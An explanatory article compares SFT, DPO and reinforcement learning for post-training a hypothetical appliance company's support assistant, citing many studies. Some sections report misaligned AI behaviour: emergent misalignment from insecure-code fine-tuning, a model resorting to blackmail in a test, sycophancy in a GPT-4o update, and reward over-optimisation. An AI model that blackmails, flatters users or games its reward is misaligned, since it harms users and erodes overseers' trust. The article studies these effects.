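After a first round of SFT, Liu and colleagues had the classifier label each training example three times. They left out the examples it got right every time. For those it got right once or twice, they used DPO, with its correct outputs as the chosen answers and its mistakes as the rejected ones. For those it got wrong all three times, they used SFT on the correct reasoning and label.

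| After this stage | Average F1 | F1 on XSTest requests |
|---|---|---|
| First round of SFT | 0.860 | 0.936 |
| SFT on cases it always got wrong | 0.864 | 0.867 |
| DPO on cases it sometimes got right | 0.878 | 0.929 |

XSTest contains many harmless requests that sound dangerous. SFT on the hard cases lowered the classifier's score on this test, and DPO recovered most of the drop.

The reason for keeping SFT is that the classifier produced no correct output for the hardest cases, so none of its own answers could be used as the chosen answer. A person or another model could write the chosen answer instead, so this is more an argument against relying on the model's own answers than against DPO.

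DPO's gain was more than three times that of the SFT stage before it, but DPO worked on the easier cases. Liu and colleagues didn't try both methods on the same cases, so their results can't show which is better. The choice of SFT examples did matter. Depending on which examples included written reasoning, the average F1 after the first round ranged from 0.828 to 0.860, a difference larger than the combined gain from the two later stages.

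### Which stage of training sets a model's values

If behaviour came mainly from preference training, a model's expressed values should change most at that stage. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked expressed values with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. They sampled answers throughout the training of four Llama and Qwen models and had GPT-4o classify each answer's stance on the topic as supportive, opposed or neutral.

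SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the three-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points. The probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca instead made the same model more supportive of immigration, by 15 points. The people who compiled these datasets wanted only to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also picked up the slant of the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

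Preference training on two popular datasets changed much less, and Bhatia and colleagues conclude that it rarely realigns a model's values. But in their results, training with SimPO, a relative of DPO, raised support for action on climate change by 27 points, more than training on Alpaca had raised support for immigration.

The researchers suspected the data was responsible, because the chosen and rejected answers in those datasets differed mostly in style and hardly at all in values. So they created 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answers were the chosen ones, DPO raised the probability of a supportive stance on immigration by 53 points. When the researchers swapped the labels, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Reinforcement learning with a reward model changed almost nothing in either direction,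 probably because it penalises drifting from the model that SFT produced.

In 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind found a pattern for safety similar to the one for opinions on immigration. The team fine-tuned the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Google's SFT data alone and compared them with the finished products. The two versions of each model were very similar in over-refusal, unsafe answers and the results of several other tests, including one for cheating on programming tasks. The team had not expected this and now plans to use SFT to improve Gemini's safety.

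This is the most direct evidence available on how a current commercial model acquires its safety behaviour, and it contradicts the idea that only preference training can teach this behaviour. However, it comes from an informal report, and the team limits its claim to Gemini. It also doesn't show that a developer could have avoided reinforcement learning altogether, because SFT answers often come from an earlier model, which may have learned to refuse well through reinforcement learning.

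### When training changes more than intended

SFT can also change behaviour that the training data never mentions. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time, saying for example that AI should rule over humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

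The effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples gave a legitimate reason for requesting insecure code, such as a computer security class. The code was equally flawed, so the model must have learned from what the examples implied about the assistant writing it.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that models learn general bad behaviour more readily than bad behaviour confined to one subject. To confine it, the researchers had to penalise changes to the model's answers on other subjects, much as Kaplan and colleagues penalised drift to protect old facts. These experiments leave little doubt that SFT can change behaviour strongly, but it is difficult to control which subjects the change affects.

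Deleting bad examples from the training data may not be enough to keep a model from learning undesirable habits. In a second 2026 report, Google DeepMind's team studied two such habits in Gemini, which sometimes doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data for Olmo, the Allen Institute's model. Both habits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but mostly didn't when the same prompts had Olmo's original answers.

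The team then traced the doubts about dates to the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's removed the habit, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play. The team suspects that when the clearest examples are gone, similar behaviour elsewhere in the data has the same effect.

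Suppose the appliance maker trains its assistant on old support conversations, some of which recommend opening the battery pack. Rewriting those conversations so that the agent explains the danger and offers a new pack would probably work better than deleting them. Deletion would leave the model without guidance on the subject, and traces of the habit might remain in other conversations.

### Testing again after later fine-tuning

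Later fine-tuning for another purpose can weaken a model's refusals, even when the new data is harmless. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) measured how much this depends on the fine-tuning method. They fine-tuned four chat models on ordinary conversations, using LoRA and three other methods that train only a small number of added values. Across the 235 resulting models they analysed, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

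The average includes large differences between methods, models and types of harm. LoRA and IA3, which rescales signals inside the model, generally preserved safety or improved it slightly. Two methods that train extra inputs to the model often reduced it. Gemma's safety declined the most, while Llama's hardly changed. Even when the overall score was stable, safety declined for some types of harm, with fraud among the largest declines.

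The median results after DPO and SFT were less than a point apart, but results varied less after DPO, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points against 9.9 for SFT. DPO also worsened scores on a test of social stereotypes slightly less than SFT did. The DPO results exclude Gemma, which the researchers couldn't train with this method for technical reasons. The preference pairs came from a general dataset favouring qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, so there was little reason to expect DPO to strengthen refusals.

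Even training the assistant on the new warranty gives the appliance maker a reason to repeat the battery tests. The company should score the two columns of paired requests separately, because a model that has become more willing to help with everything will do better on the harmless requests but worse on the ones it should refuse.

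## Where preference training fails

Preference training learns from judgements between answers, and each judgement provides very little information about a missing fact. Suppose the appliance maker wants its assistant to know the company's founding date, which falls somewhere in the last hundred years. There are about 36,500 possible dates, so identifying the right one takes about 15 bits of information (log₂ 36,500). One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A judge who chooses between two of the model's own answers supplies at most one bit.

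In practice the judge usually supplies less information. If both dates are wrong, the judge can only prefer the closer or better-worded one, and training then makes a wrong date more probable. A verifiable reward that checks for the exact date is no better, because a wrong answer rules out only one date in 36,500, which provides about 0.00004 bits. Training can only reward answers that the model samples, and if the model guesses at random, 1,000 samples have a 2.7% chance of including the right date.

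The argument doesn't apply if someone writes the chosen answer from the company's records, because that answer contains the date and therefore all 15 bits. Preference training can then teach the fact, but the preference judgement adds little, since SFT could train on the same answer.

When a model has stored a fact but recalls it only sometimes, some of its samples already contain the right answer, and a one-bit preference label is enough to mark that answer as better. Preference training should therefore be more useful for eliciting stored facts than for teaching new ones.

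### True answers among the rejected

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) tested this division of labour by storing facts in a model through continued pretraining on synthetic text, then using DPO to help the model recall them. In each preference pair, the chosen answer came from the source material, and the rejected answer was the model's own reply to the same question.

One of the tests used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long articles and stories, with synthetic text of the kind EntiGraph produces. About two thirds of the rejected answers were factually correct. In one pair, the question was how a character called Charlie responds to the Chrysler Building in a ruined city. Both answers gave the right option, that its grandeur feels hollow with nobody left alive. The rejected answer was only longer and worded differently, but DPO would still have trained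 the model to make it less likely.

Yamamoto and Kawahara's remedy starts with a language model that judges whether each rejected answer is factually correct. Where it is wrong, DPO proceeds as usual. Where it is right, they swap the chosen and rejected answers, so that training pushes the style in the opposite direction. They give the swapped pairs a weight of

w = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong.

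They illustrate this with five pairs. Two differ in fact and style, and three differ only in style, so p is 0.4 and w is 2/3. If each difference contributes one unit, the totals are as follows (the two middle rows extend their example):

| Treatment of the three style-only pairs | Push on style | Push on fact |
|---|---|---|
| Train on them as usual | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| Leave them out | 2 | 2 |
| Swap them at full weight | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 |
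| Swap them with a weight of 2/3 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 |

The other two pairs also differ in style, so leaving out the style-only pairs isn't enough. The cancellation assumes the style difference is about the same in every pair, and is exact only at the start of training.

The second test, AToKE, covers facts that change over time. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and then for Arsenal until 1976, and the model has to name the right club for a given period. The appliance maker's two warranty terms pose the same problem. In AToKE, 85% of the rejected answers were correct.

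| Stage | QuALITY | AToKE |
|---|---|---|
| Before continued pretraining | 41.2% | 8.6% |
| After continued pretraining | 56.2% | 88.5% |
| Then ordinary DPO | 56.0% | 73.8% |
| Or DPO with swapped pairs | 59.2% | 98.2% |

On AToKE, ordinary DPO damaged knowledge the model had just acquired, while the swapped version raised overall accuracy to 0.982. Results from two other models support the explanation. Ordinary DPO lowered accuracy by 36 points in Qwen3-8B, where only 13% of the rejected answers were wrong, and by one point in a small Gemma model, where 73% were wrong.

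The QuALITY gain is less certain. Over three runs, the swapped version averaged 58.6% at its best checkpoint but 56.8% at the end of training, barely above the starting point. The AToKE results come from a single run per model. Yamamoto and Kawahara didn't try SFT on the same chosen answers, so although their results show that swapping improves DPO, they don't establish that recall needs preference training.

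The remedy also made answers much longer. On AToKE, the average answer grew from 6 words to 272, and 18% of answers exceeded 1,000 words, mostly by repeating the same sentence or two. The judge still accepted an answer if it contained the right fact and no contradiction, but the appliance maker could not accept answers over its 120-word limit.

A company with a few hundred pairs can avoid most of this by writing both answers in the same style and changing only the fact. With a larger set, someone should read a sample of the rejected answers and count how many are true. The labels in public datasets are also worth checking. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) scored five open DPO datasets with a separate reward model. In four of them, the scores matched the labelled preference in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the mismatches may be the reward model's mistakes,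 but they show which pairs a person should read first.

### Length

Length is the most familiar style difference that DPO learns. The margin in the DPO loss sums changes in log-probability over all the tokens of an answer. If training makes every token about 1% less likely, a 100-token answer contributes about 1 nat to the margin and a 300-token answer about 3. Making long rejected answers less likely is therefore an easy way to lower the loss.

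In Yamamoto and Kawahara's QuALITY data, the rejected answer was longer than the chosen one in at least 98% of pairs. After ordinary DPO, the model's average answer shrank from 28 words to 15. They also tried SamPO, a version of DPO that counts the same number of tokens from both answers. Accuracy rose slightly, to 57.3%, but the answers shrank to two words, such as "Answer: C." The model still learned from the pairs to give short answers, even though SamPO corrects for the difference in length.

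In general-purpose chatbot data, the bias is more often towards longer answers, because raters tend to prefer them. Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that DPO can exaggerate this bias, so that the model writes longer answers than those it was trained on.

A simple check is to count how often the chosen answer is the shorter one. If it is shorter in 90% of pairs, a model can satisfy most of them just by learning to write shorter answers. The appliance maker wants the model to learn brevity from its word-limit pairs, but the two answers in each battery pair should be about equally long. Otherwise the assistant may learn to leave out the warning along with the forbidden advice. The company should also compare the average length of answers to the same customer questions before and after training.

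### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO can widen the gap between the chosen and rejected answers while making both less likely. Suppose both start with a probability of 0.20, and training lowers the chosen answer to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.001. Relative to the starting probabilities, the margin is log 0.5 − log 0.005, or 4.6 nats. At a beta of 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.489, even though the chosen answer is half as likely as before and other answers have gained a combined probability of 0.299.

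Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It does little harm if the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one. To see which answers gain, they trained small models to give one-word answers to a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

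Their explanation uses the vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent words in a model. Training on this pair moves the model's internal state in the direction of "No" minus "Never". The subtraction cancels what the two words have in common, including most of their negative meaning. In a made-up example with two numbers per word, for agreement and emphasis, "Yes" could be (1, 0), "No" (−1, 0) and "Never" (−1.2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is then (0.2, −1). Multiplying each word's numbers by the matching numbers in that difference and adding the results gives the change in the word's score, which is +0.2 for "Yes", −0.2 for "No" and −1.24 for "Never". Once "Never" has become rare, further training mostly moves probability from "No" to "Yes".

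Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request in a set and ranked refusals above other answers. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model decided which one to prefer. After DPO, the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although the training's only purpose was to make it refuse.

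They predict which pairs cause displacement with a similarity score called CHES:

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − H(chosen) · H(chosen)

H is the sum of the model's internal vectors over the positions of an answer, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training on groups of 512 pairs with higher scores made the chosen answers less likely, while training on the groups with the lowest scores made them more likely. The experiment on the safety data used a length-corrected version of the score. There, DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less.

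This complicates the use of pairs that differ only in an exclamation mark. Such pairs isolate the rule, but the two answers in each pair are almost the same by the CHES measure. A developer who uses them should probably add an SFT loss and track the probability of the chosen answers during training. Changing the loss may also help. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports less displacement with a modified version of DPO, but compares it with only two other losses.

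Displacement is especially risky for facts, because nearly every alternative to a correct answer such as "three years" is wrong. With style, a friendly sentence that loses probability may lose it to another friendly sentence. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that DPO has tended to worsen performance in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are right.

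Preference training can damage performance on some tasks even when the chosen answers stay as probable as before. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times with DPO and an SFT loss, using questions about company filings. The probability of the chosen answers barely changed, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin came from pushing down rejected answers. Accuracy hardly changed when the model had to extract details from a filing, but fell by 30 points when it had to sort questions into five categories. The sorting task required a bare label, while most of the training pairs favoured long analytical prose and none included that task. Yuan didn't run a version without the SFT loss, so the cause remains uncertain, but the result is a reason to test tasks that the preference data leaves out.

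### Code completion

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly DPO can do on data that suits other methods. The researchers wanted to stop small models from inventing names when they fill a gap in a program. They built about 100,000 pairs. In each pair, the chosen answer was the developer's actual code, and the rejected answer was a plausible alternative in which a larger model had invented a method, parameter, variable or import.

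The researchers trained two Qwen models on the data. SFT used only the chosen answers, while DPO and ORPO also used the rejected ones. The table shows how often the models reproduced the developer's code exactly on a separate test of 1,950 gaps. For the last column, the researchers cut each model's answer to the right number of lines before scoring it.

| Training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 7 billion, cut to length |
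|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| SFT | 58.7% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| DPO | 13.3% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

SFT came within a point of ORPO without using any rejected answers, while DPO left both models far worse than before. Erfanian and colleagues explain this by arguing that carefully selected answers already contain most of what comparing them with bad ones would add, and that DPO failed to teach the models where to stop. Every chosen answer ends where the gap ends, so SFT trains the model to stop there. But DPO can favour any text that differs from the rejected answer, including text that runs on too long.

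Both explanations have limits. Cutting the answers to length recovered only 1.6 points for the larger DPO model and 3.6 for the smaller one, so most of the errors came before the point where the model should have stopped. The researchers describe the training data as curated for difficulty, but they didn't select the main set that way. SFT seems to have succeeded more because of 100,000 examples of good code than because of the invented mistakes.

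Displacement is a plausible cause of the rest, because the two answers in a pair often differed by one name and ORPO's loss includes an SFT term that DPO's lacks. Erfanian and colleagues don't report how the probability of the chosen answers changed or which beta and learning rate they used for DPO, and they don't mention an SFT stage before it. If they used the same learning rate as for SFT, it was ten times the rate that Yamamoto and Kawahara call common for DPO on models of this size. The experiment is therefore better evidence for trying SFT first than for a general ranking of the methods.

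A developer who sees a similar collapse can repeat the cutting test. If the shortened answers are right, the model is failing to stop, and an SFT loss on complete answers, including their end marker, should help. If the shortened answers are still wrong, the next things to check are the probability of the chosen answers and the learning rate.

### Learning to agree

Raters' preferences can contain errors that no change to the loss will fix. A rater may prefer a confident answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't. A model trained on such ratings can become sycophantic and tell users what they want to hear. Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found in 2023 that both people and reward models sometimes preferred well-written sycophantic answers to correct ones.

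OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. According to the company, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, had weakened the main reward, which had limited this sycophancy. OpenAI's tests before release had not specifically measured sycophancy.

The appliance maker could easily create the same problem by training on customer ratings. A customer whose warranty has expired will probably rate an assistant higher if it says the repair is free. Raters should therefore check factual claims against the company's records, and customer satisfaction should count only in comparisons between correct answers.

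To test for sycophancy, the company can ask the same question with and without a customer's opinion. "Does my 2022 vacuum have a three-year warranty?" and "I'm sure my 2022 vacuum has a three-year warranty, doesn't it?" should get the same answer. The test should also include customers who are right, because otherwise an assistant that contradicts everyone will pass. SFT can help reduce sycophancy. Wei and colleagues at Google did this in 2023 by fine-tuning models on synthetic examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on whether a claim was true.

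### Training past the best point

Even a good measure of quality can become misleading when a language model is heavily optimised to score well on it. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its judgements, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The scores given by the smaller models kept rising, but those given by the large model rose at first and then fell. The language models had learned to exploit the smaller models' errors, which is known as over-optimisation.

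DPO has no separate reward model, but its performance can similarly peak and then fall during training. At a learning rate of 0.000001, Yamamoto and Kawahara's ordinary DPO model peaked at 52.8% on QuALITY and ended at 47.0%. Their version with swapped pairs fell from 56.6% to 50.6%, so removing the style bias didn't prevent the decline. Halving the learning rate reduced both drops to less than 1.5 points.

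The training loss can't reveal this kind of decline, so the developer should score the saved checkpoints on what the company wants, such as correct warranty answers and the share of battery answers that are both safe and useful. People or a judge that played no part in training should do some of the scoring. If quality falls while the reward or the margin rises, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, lower the learning rate or raise beta.

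The questions used to choose the checkpoint should also be separate from those in the final test. Yamamoto and Kawahara reported their best checkpoints on the same QuALITY questions they used to compare methods, which makes every method look somewhat better than it would on new questions.

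## Choosing a method and an order of training

Each of the assistant's faults has several possible remedies. For example, a line in the prompt, a retrieved document or a few hundred training examples could correct the warranty answer. These remedies differ in cost and what else they may break, and the experiments only partly support published advice on choosing between them.

### OpenAI's advice and the evidence

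OpenAI's 2025 guide favours SFT for tone and format, and retrieval for entirely new knowledge. It also suggests SFT for correcting failures to follow instructions and for emphasising knowledge the model already has. It recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as politeness, and reinforcement learning for tasks that the model can already partly do and that have a measurable result.

Most of this fits the evidence. SFT taught Gemini ten tones and produced most of Tülu 3's compliance with checkable rules. The advice on new knowledge is a good default because SFT and prompt distillation can teach facts but take more work than retrieval.

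OpenAI also recommends DPO for compliance with legal, ethical and safety standards, though the evidence for this use is mixed. Models trained with ORPO gave the fewest harmful answers in one comparison, but Google DeepMind found that Gemini models trained with SFT alone were about as safe as the finished products.

The guide lists tone under both SFT and DPO, and its worked example doesn't show which is better. The example uses DPO to train GPT-4.1 mini to sound like the support agent of an invented company, Good Vibes Corp. The chosen answers came from GPT-4.1 mini itself, with a prompt telling it to be extremely energetic and friendly. The model could already write this way when prompted, and training only makes it do so without the prompt. SFT on the friendly answers might have done the same. The answers in each pair also differ in length. In the sample pair, the chosen answer has 48 words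 and the rejected one has seven, so this design suits a company with a word limit poorly.

In the guide, OpenAI recommends running SFT on some of the preferred answers before DPO. It argues that DPO then has less to change, which makes training more stable. OpenAI gives no experiment to support the claim, but other researchers have tested it.

### Fine-tuning services that are closing

OpenAI is closing the platform it wrote this guide for. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. Remaining customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027.

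Models already trained on the platform will soon stop working. OpenAI offered SFT only for three GPT-4.1 models. The shutdown date for the smallest, GPT-4.1 nano, was 23 October 2026, and OpenAI plans to shut down the other two, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January 2027. A model trained in the first days of January would therefore work for less than two weeks, unless the customer could arrange dedicated capacity.

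Developers can still fine-tune elsewhere. Microsoft kept GPT-4o training open to customers who had started by 31 March 2026, and promised to continue it until at least the end of September. It plans to retire the resulting models on 31 March 2027. Tessl (2026), a software company's blog, points out that Google and Amazon still offer managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Claude, and that the closure doesn't affect models whose weights anyone can download.

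The closure is a reason for a company to keep its training data, test questions and settings outside any one service, so that it can repeat the work on another model. It isn't evidence against either training method.

### Dividing a budget between examples and pairs

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested how best to divide a fixed amount of data between SFT and preference training. They did more than 1,000 training runs on Llama and Qwen models with one to eight billion parameters. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following IFEval's checkable instructions and solving school mathematics problems.

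For each task, they varied the total from 100 to 20,000 items. They also varied the share of SFT examples from 100% to 0% in steps of 25 percentage points, with DPO pairs making up the rest. For example, a total of 10,000 items with a 25% SFT share meant SFT on 2,500 examples followed by DPO on 7,500 pairs.

Below 1,000 items, SFT alone worked best. With more data, results generally improved as the share of preference data grew, as long as some SFT remained. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 items with 25% SFT did about as well as 20,000 items with 75% SFT. The larger set had 12 times as many SFT examples and more preference pairs, so most of the extra examples seem to have added nothing. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

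The boundary at 1,000 items is approximate. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) studied the same four abilities in models with up to 14 billion parameters and found that results below 5,000 items were noisy and sometimes got worse with more data.

Two studies of reinforcement learning reached partly different conclusions. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided eight passes through the data between SFT and reinforcement learning. A little SFT followed by more reinforcement learning gave the best balance between performance on familiar and unfamiliar problems. Reinforcement learning alone did worse than these mixtures, especially on unfamiliar problems.

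*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), by contrast, found that a larger fine-tuning budget shifted the best split towards SFT when the quality of pretraining stayed the same. Errors in the SFT data shifted it back towards reinforcement learning. The two results can both be true, because this study measured the budget in computation and Raghavendra and colleagues measured it in training items. A company short of good examples has a different problem from one short of computing power.

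None of Raghavendra and colleagues' tasks involved teaching new facts or eliminating a rare violation. Their results are useful for improving general helpfulness or summaries, but they aren't evidence that the appliance maker should spend three quarters of its warranty budget on preference pairs.

### Why some SFT should come first

Raghavendra and colleagues also ran DPO directly on pretrained models. The smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. The larger ones eventually improved at writing summaries and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT before DPO raised mathematics scores by 15–20%. Gains in following instructions were more gradual.

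The researchers read 50 mathematics answers from each of several Llama models to find out why. The pretrained model often gave a bare number, although it was prompted for numbered steps. DPO alone made it more likely to write steps, but it didn't learn the exact format and often rambled.

It is plausible that SFT makes a kind of answer available and preference training makes the good version of it more frequent. One problem illustrates this, though it is only a single example. Two pairs of heels, one costing $33 and the other twice as much, together cost five dollars less than a pair of boots, so the boots cost $104. The pretrained model answered $200. After DPO alone on 10,000 pairs, the model repeated a meaningless line about the total cost. After SFT on 1,000 examples, it set out the steps properly but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding them. After the same SFT followed by DPO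 on 9,000 pairs, it got the right answer.

The penalty for drifting from the reference model explains part of the difficulty. If the reference almost never writes step-by-step answers, a model that starts writing them moves far from it. Lowering beta, which weakens the penalty, helped slightly.

But the source of the data may have exaggerated the benefit of SFT. The answers in the mathematics pairs came from a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been through SFT on 1,000 mathematics examples. The pairs were therefore close to on-policy data for the run that began with 1,000 SFT examples, but not for the pretrained model.

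The appliance maker's assistant also starts from a chat model rather than a pretrained one, and the model's developers have already used SFT to teach it to answer customers in complete sentences. The company can therefore train directly on preference pairs for behaviour the model already shows, but it will need SFT first for any new behaviour.

If the company uses both methods, it should use different prompts for each. Raghavendra and colleagues did so because reusing prompts gave worse results in their early experiments. They give no figures, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's recipe, in which the answers used for SFT also appear in the DPO pairs.

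### Matching the method to the diagnosis

The prompt tests and failure counts described earlier provide most of what a developer needs to choose a method:

| What the tests show | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing or outdated and may change again | Put it in the prompt or use retrieval | The documents go out of date |
| A fact is missing but stable, and retrieval is impractical | SFT on varied questions and answers | Damage to facts the model already had |
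| The model never produces the wanted behaviour | SFT on examples of it | The model copies other features of the examples |
| The model produces the behaviour unreliably | Preference pairs, preferably from its own answers | The pairs teach length or style instead |
| A program can check the rule | Automatic repair, or training with a verifiable reward | Answers pass the check but are useless |
| One violation is too many | An external filter or a fixed reply, in addition to any training | The filter blocks good answers or misses bad ones |

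"Never" in the third row means that the model fails even with clear instructions and examples in its prompt. A cold default tone doesn't qualify if the model becomes friendly on request.

The difference between "never" and "unreliably" matters because preference training on a model's own answers needs both good and bad ones. Suppose a developer samples eight answers to each prompt and can make a pair whenever at least one is good and at least one is bad. If a share q of answers is good and the samples are independent, the chance of getting a usable pair is

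1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸

| Share of good answers | Prompts that yield a pair |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

Pairs of good and bad answers are easy to collect when a model shows the desired behaviour only some of the time, and hard to collect when it almost never or almost always does. If it almost never does, someone has to write the good answers, and SFT can use them directly. The classifier DT-Guard kept SFT for its hardest cases for this reason. If the model almost always shows the behaviour, the developer has to search for violations or write them.

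### The four faults of the support assistant

The company should put the warranty terms in the prompt or retrieve them. The untrained model used the right term every time it had the fact in its prompt, and the company has already changed the term once. If the company later needs the model to work without that information in the prompt, it can use SFT with questions about purchases made before and after the January 2024 cut-off.

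One line in the prompt is enough to set the tone, because "Be warm and friendly" made nearly all the answers friendly. SFT on several hundred answers makes sense if the assistant must keep the tone without instructions. Training on preference pairs is worth trying if readers can reliably pick the better of two friendly answers but the company can't describe what makes it better.

For the 120-word limit, the company can count the words in each answer and ask the model for another when the first is too long. With the limit in the prompt, one answer in ten is too long. If second attempts fail at the same rate, independently of the first, one customer in a hundred will still get an answer that is too long. But some questions will probably produce long answers every time, so asking the model to shorten the existing answer may work better.

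If these repairs take too long, the developer can train with a verifiable reward. The reward should also depend on whether the answer solves the customer's problem. The developer can instead train on preference pairs, which are easy to collect because half the answers break the limit when the prompt doesn't mention it.

The battery rule needs several safeguards. The prompt should state that the pack is sealed and that the model must not advise customers to open it. In the invented test results, this reduced violations from 9 to 2 in 500 answers. At the lower rate, 10,000 battery questions would still produce about 40 dangerous answers. A filter that catches 95% of them would leave two. When customers plainly ask how to open the pack, a fixed reply written by the company would be safer still, because the model writes nothing.

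Training can reduce the number of bad answers that reach the filter. The SFT examples should include harmless neighbouring questions and answers that begin badly and then correct themselves. To collect rejected answers for preference pairs, the company should sample the model without the rule in the prompt, because violations are then more frequent. At a violation rate of 9 in 500, it would need about 5,600 samples to find 100 rejected answers, compared with 25,000 at 2 in 500.

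The company may not need to train anything at first to fix these four faults. It should measure the assistant with the improved prompt, retrieval and filter all in place, because training has to improve on that system, not on the original assistant.

### What 5,000 items would cost

If the company does train, data may cost very little. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for GPT-4o to write each SFT example in early 2025 and $0.0011 for each preference annotation. At those prices, the 5,000 items from their comparison, with 25% SFT, would cost:

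1,250 × $0.0023 + 3,750 × $0.0011 = $2.88 + $4.13 = $7.00 (after rounding)

SFT examples alone would cost $11.50. The pairs cost little in the mathematics task because the researchers' own small model wrote the answers and GPT-4o only scored them. If a stronger model has to write the chosen answer, a pair will usually cost at least as much as an SFT example.

Human annotation changes the comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues cite earlier estimates of $0.50–1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a preference judgement:

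| Plan | GPT-4o, early 2025 | Human annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 SFT examples | $11.50 | $2,500–5,000 |
| 1,250 SFT examples and 3,750 pairs | $7.00 | About $3,140–3,760 |

Mixing SFT with preference training is cheaper than SFT alone only if writing an example costs more than judging a pair of answers. At $0.50 per example, SFT alone costs about $640 less. Judging is also not always quicker than writing. A lawyer may prefer writing one sentence to checking two long answers against a contract.

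Computing costs are small at this scale. The researchers trained on 10,000 examples in about an hour. Renting the type of GPU they used cost about $1.75 an hour, or $0.000175 per example. (They give the figure as $0.00001, which doesn't follow from their other numbers.) Checking the data costs far more, because at 30 seconds per item, 5,000 items take about 42 hours of someone's time.

A $4.50 difference is too small to be the reason for choosing a method. The company could spend its checking time on a few hundred carefully written warranty questions and battery examples, measure the result, and generate thousands of items only if performance is still improving.

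### The order of stages

Where a developer needs several kinds of training, this order is reasonable:

1. Teach new facts, mixing in known facts and ordinary conversations.
2. Restore any general abilities that this damaged.
3. Use SFT for new formats, tones and other behaviour that the model doesn't yet show.
4. Sample answers from the resulting model and use them for preference training.
5. Use verifiable rewards for the rules that a program can check.

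The last three steps follow the order of Tülu 3. Facts come first because teaching them can require a lot of training, which may undo behaviour the model learned earlier. Preference pairs come after SFT because SFT changes the model's answers, so pairs collected before it may show mistakes the model no longer makes.

No experiment has compared every order. A small project can combine steps. If the warranty answers are friendly and under 120 words, a single SFT run can teach the fact without teaching a cold tone or long answers. The order matters more as a developer adds more training.

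### Restoring behaviour after training on company documents

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) shows how much the first step, training on documents, can weaken a model's ability to follow instructions. The company wanted an internal assistant that knew its documents and still followed instructions, so it trained Qwen3-8B, which could already follow instructions, on those documents. Training on documents alone raised accuracy on questions about the company from 18% to 43%, but lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 85% to 45%.

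Mixing ordinary conversations into the documents prevented most of the damage. Thinking Machines took prompts from Tülu 3's training data and had the original Qwen3-8B answer them. When these conversations made up 30% of the mixture, the IFEval score fell only to 79%, but the model learned less about the company. No mixture kept the original score. With LoRA, the model learned less and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

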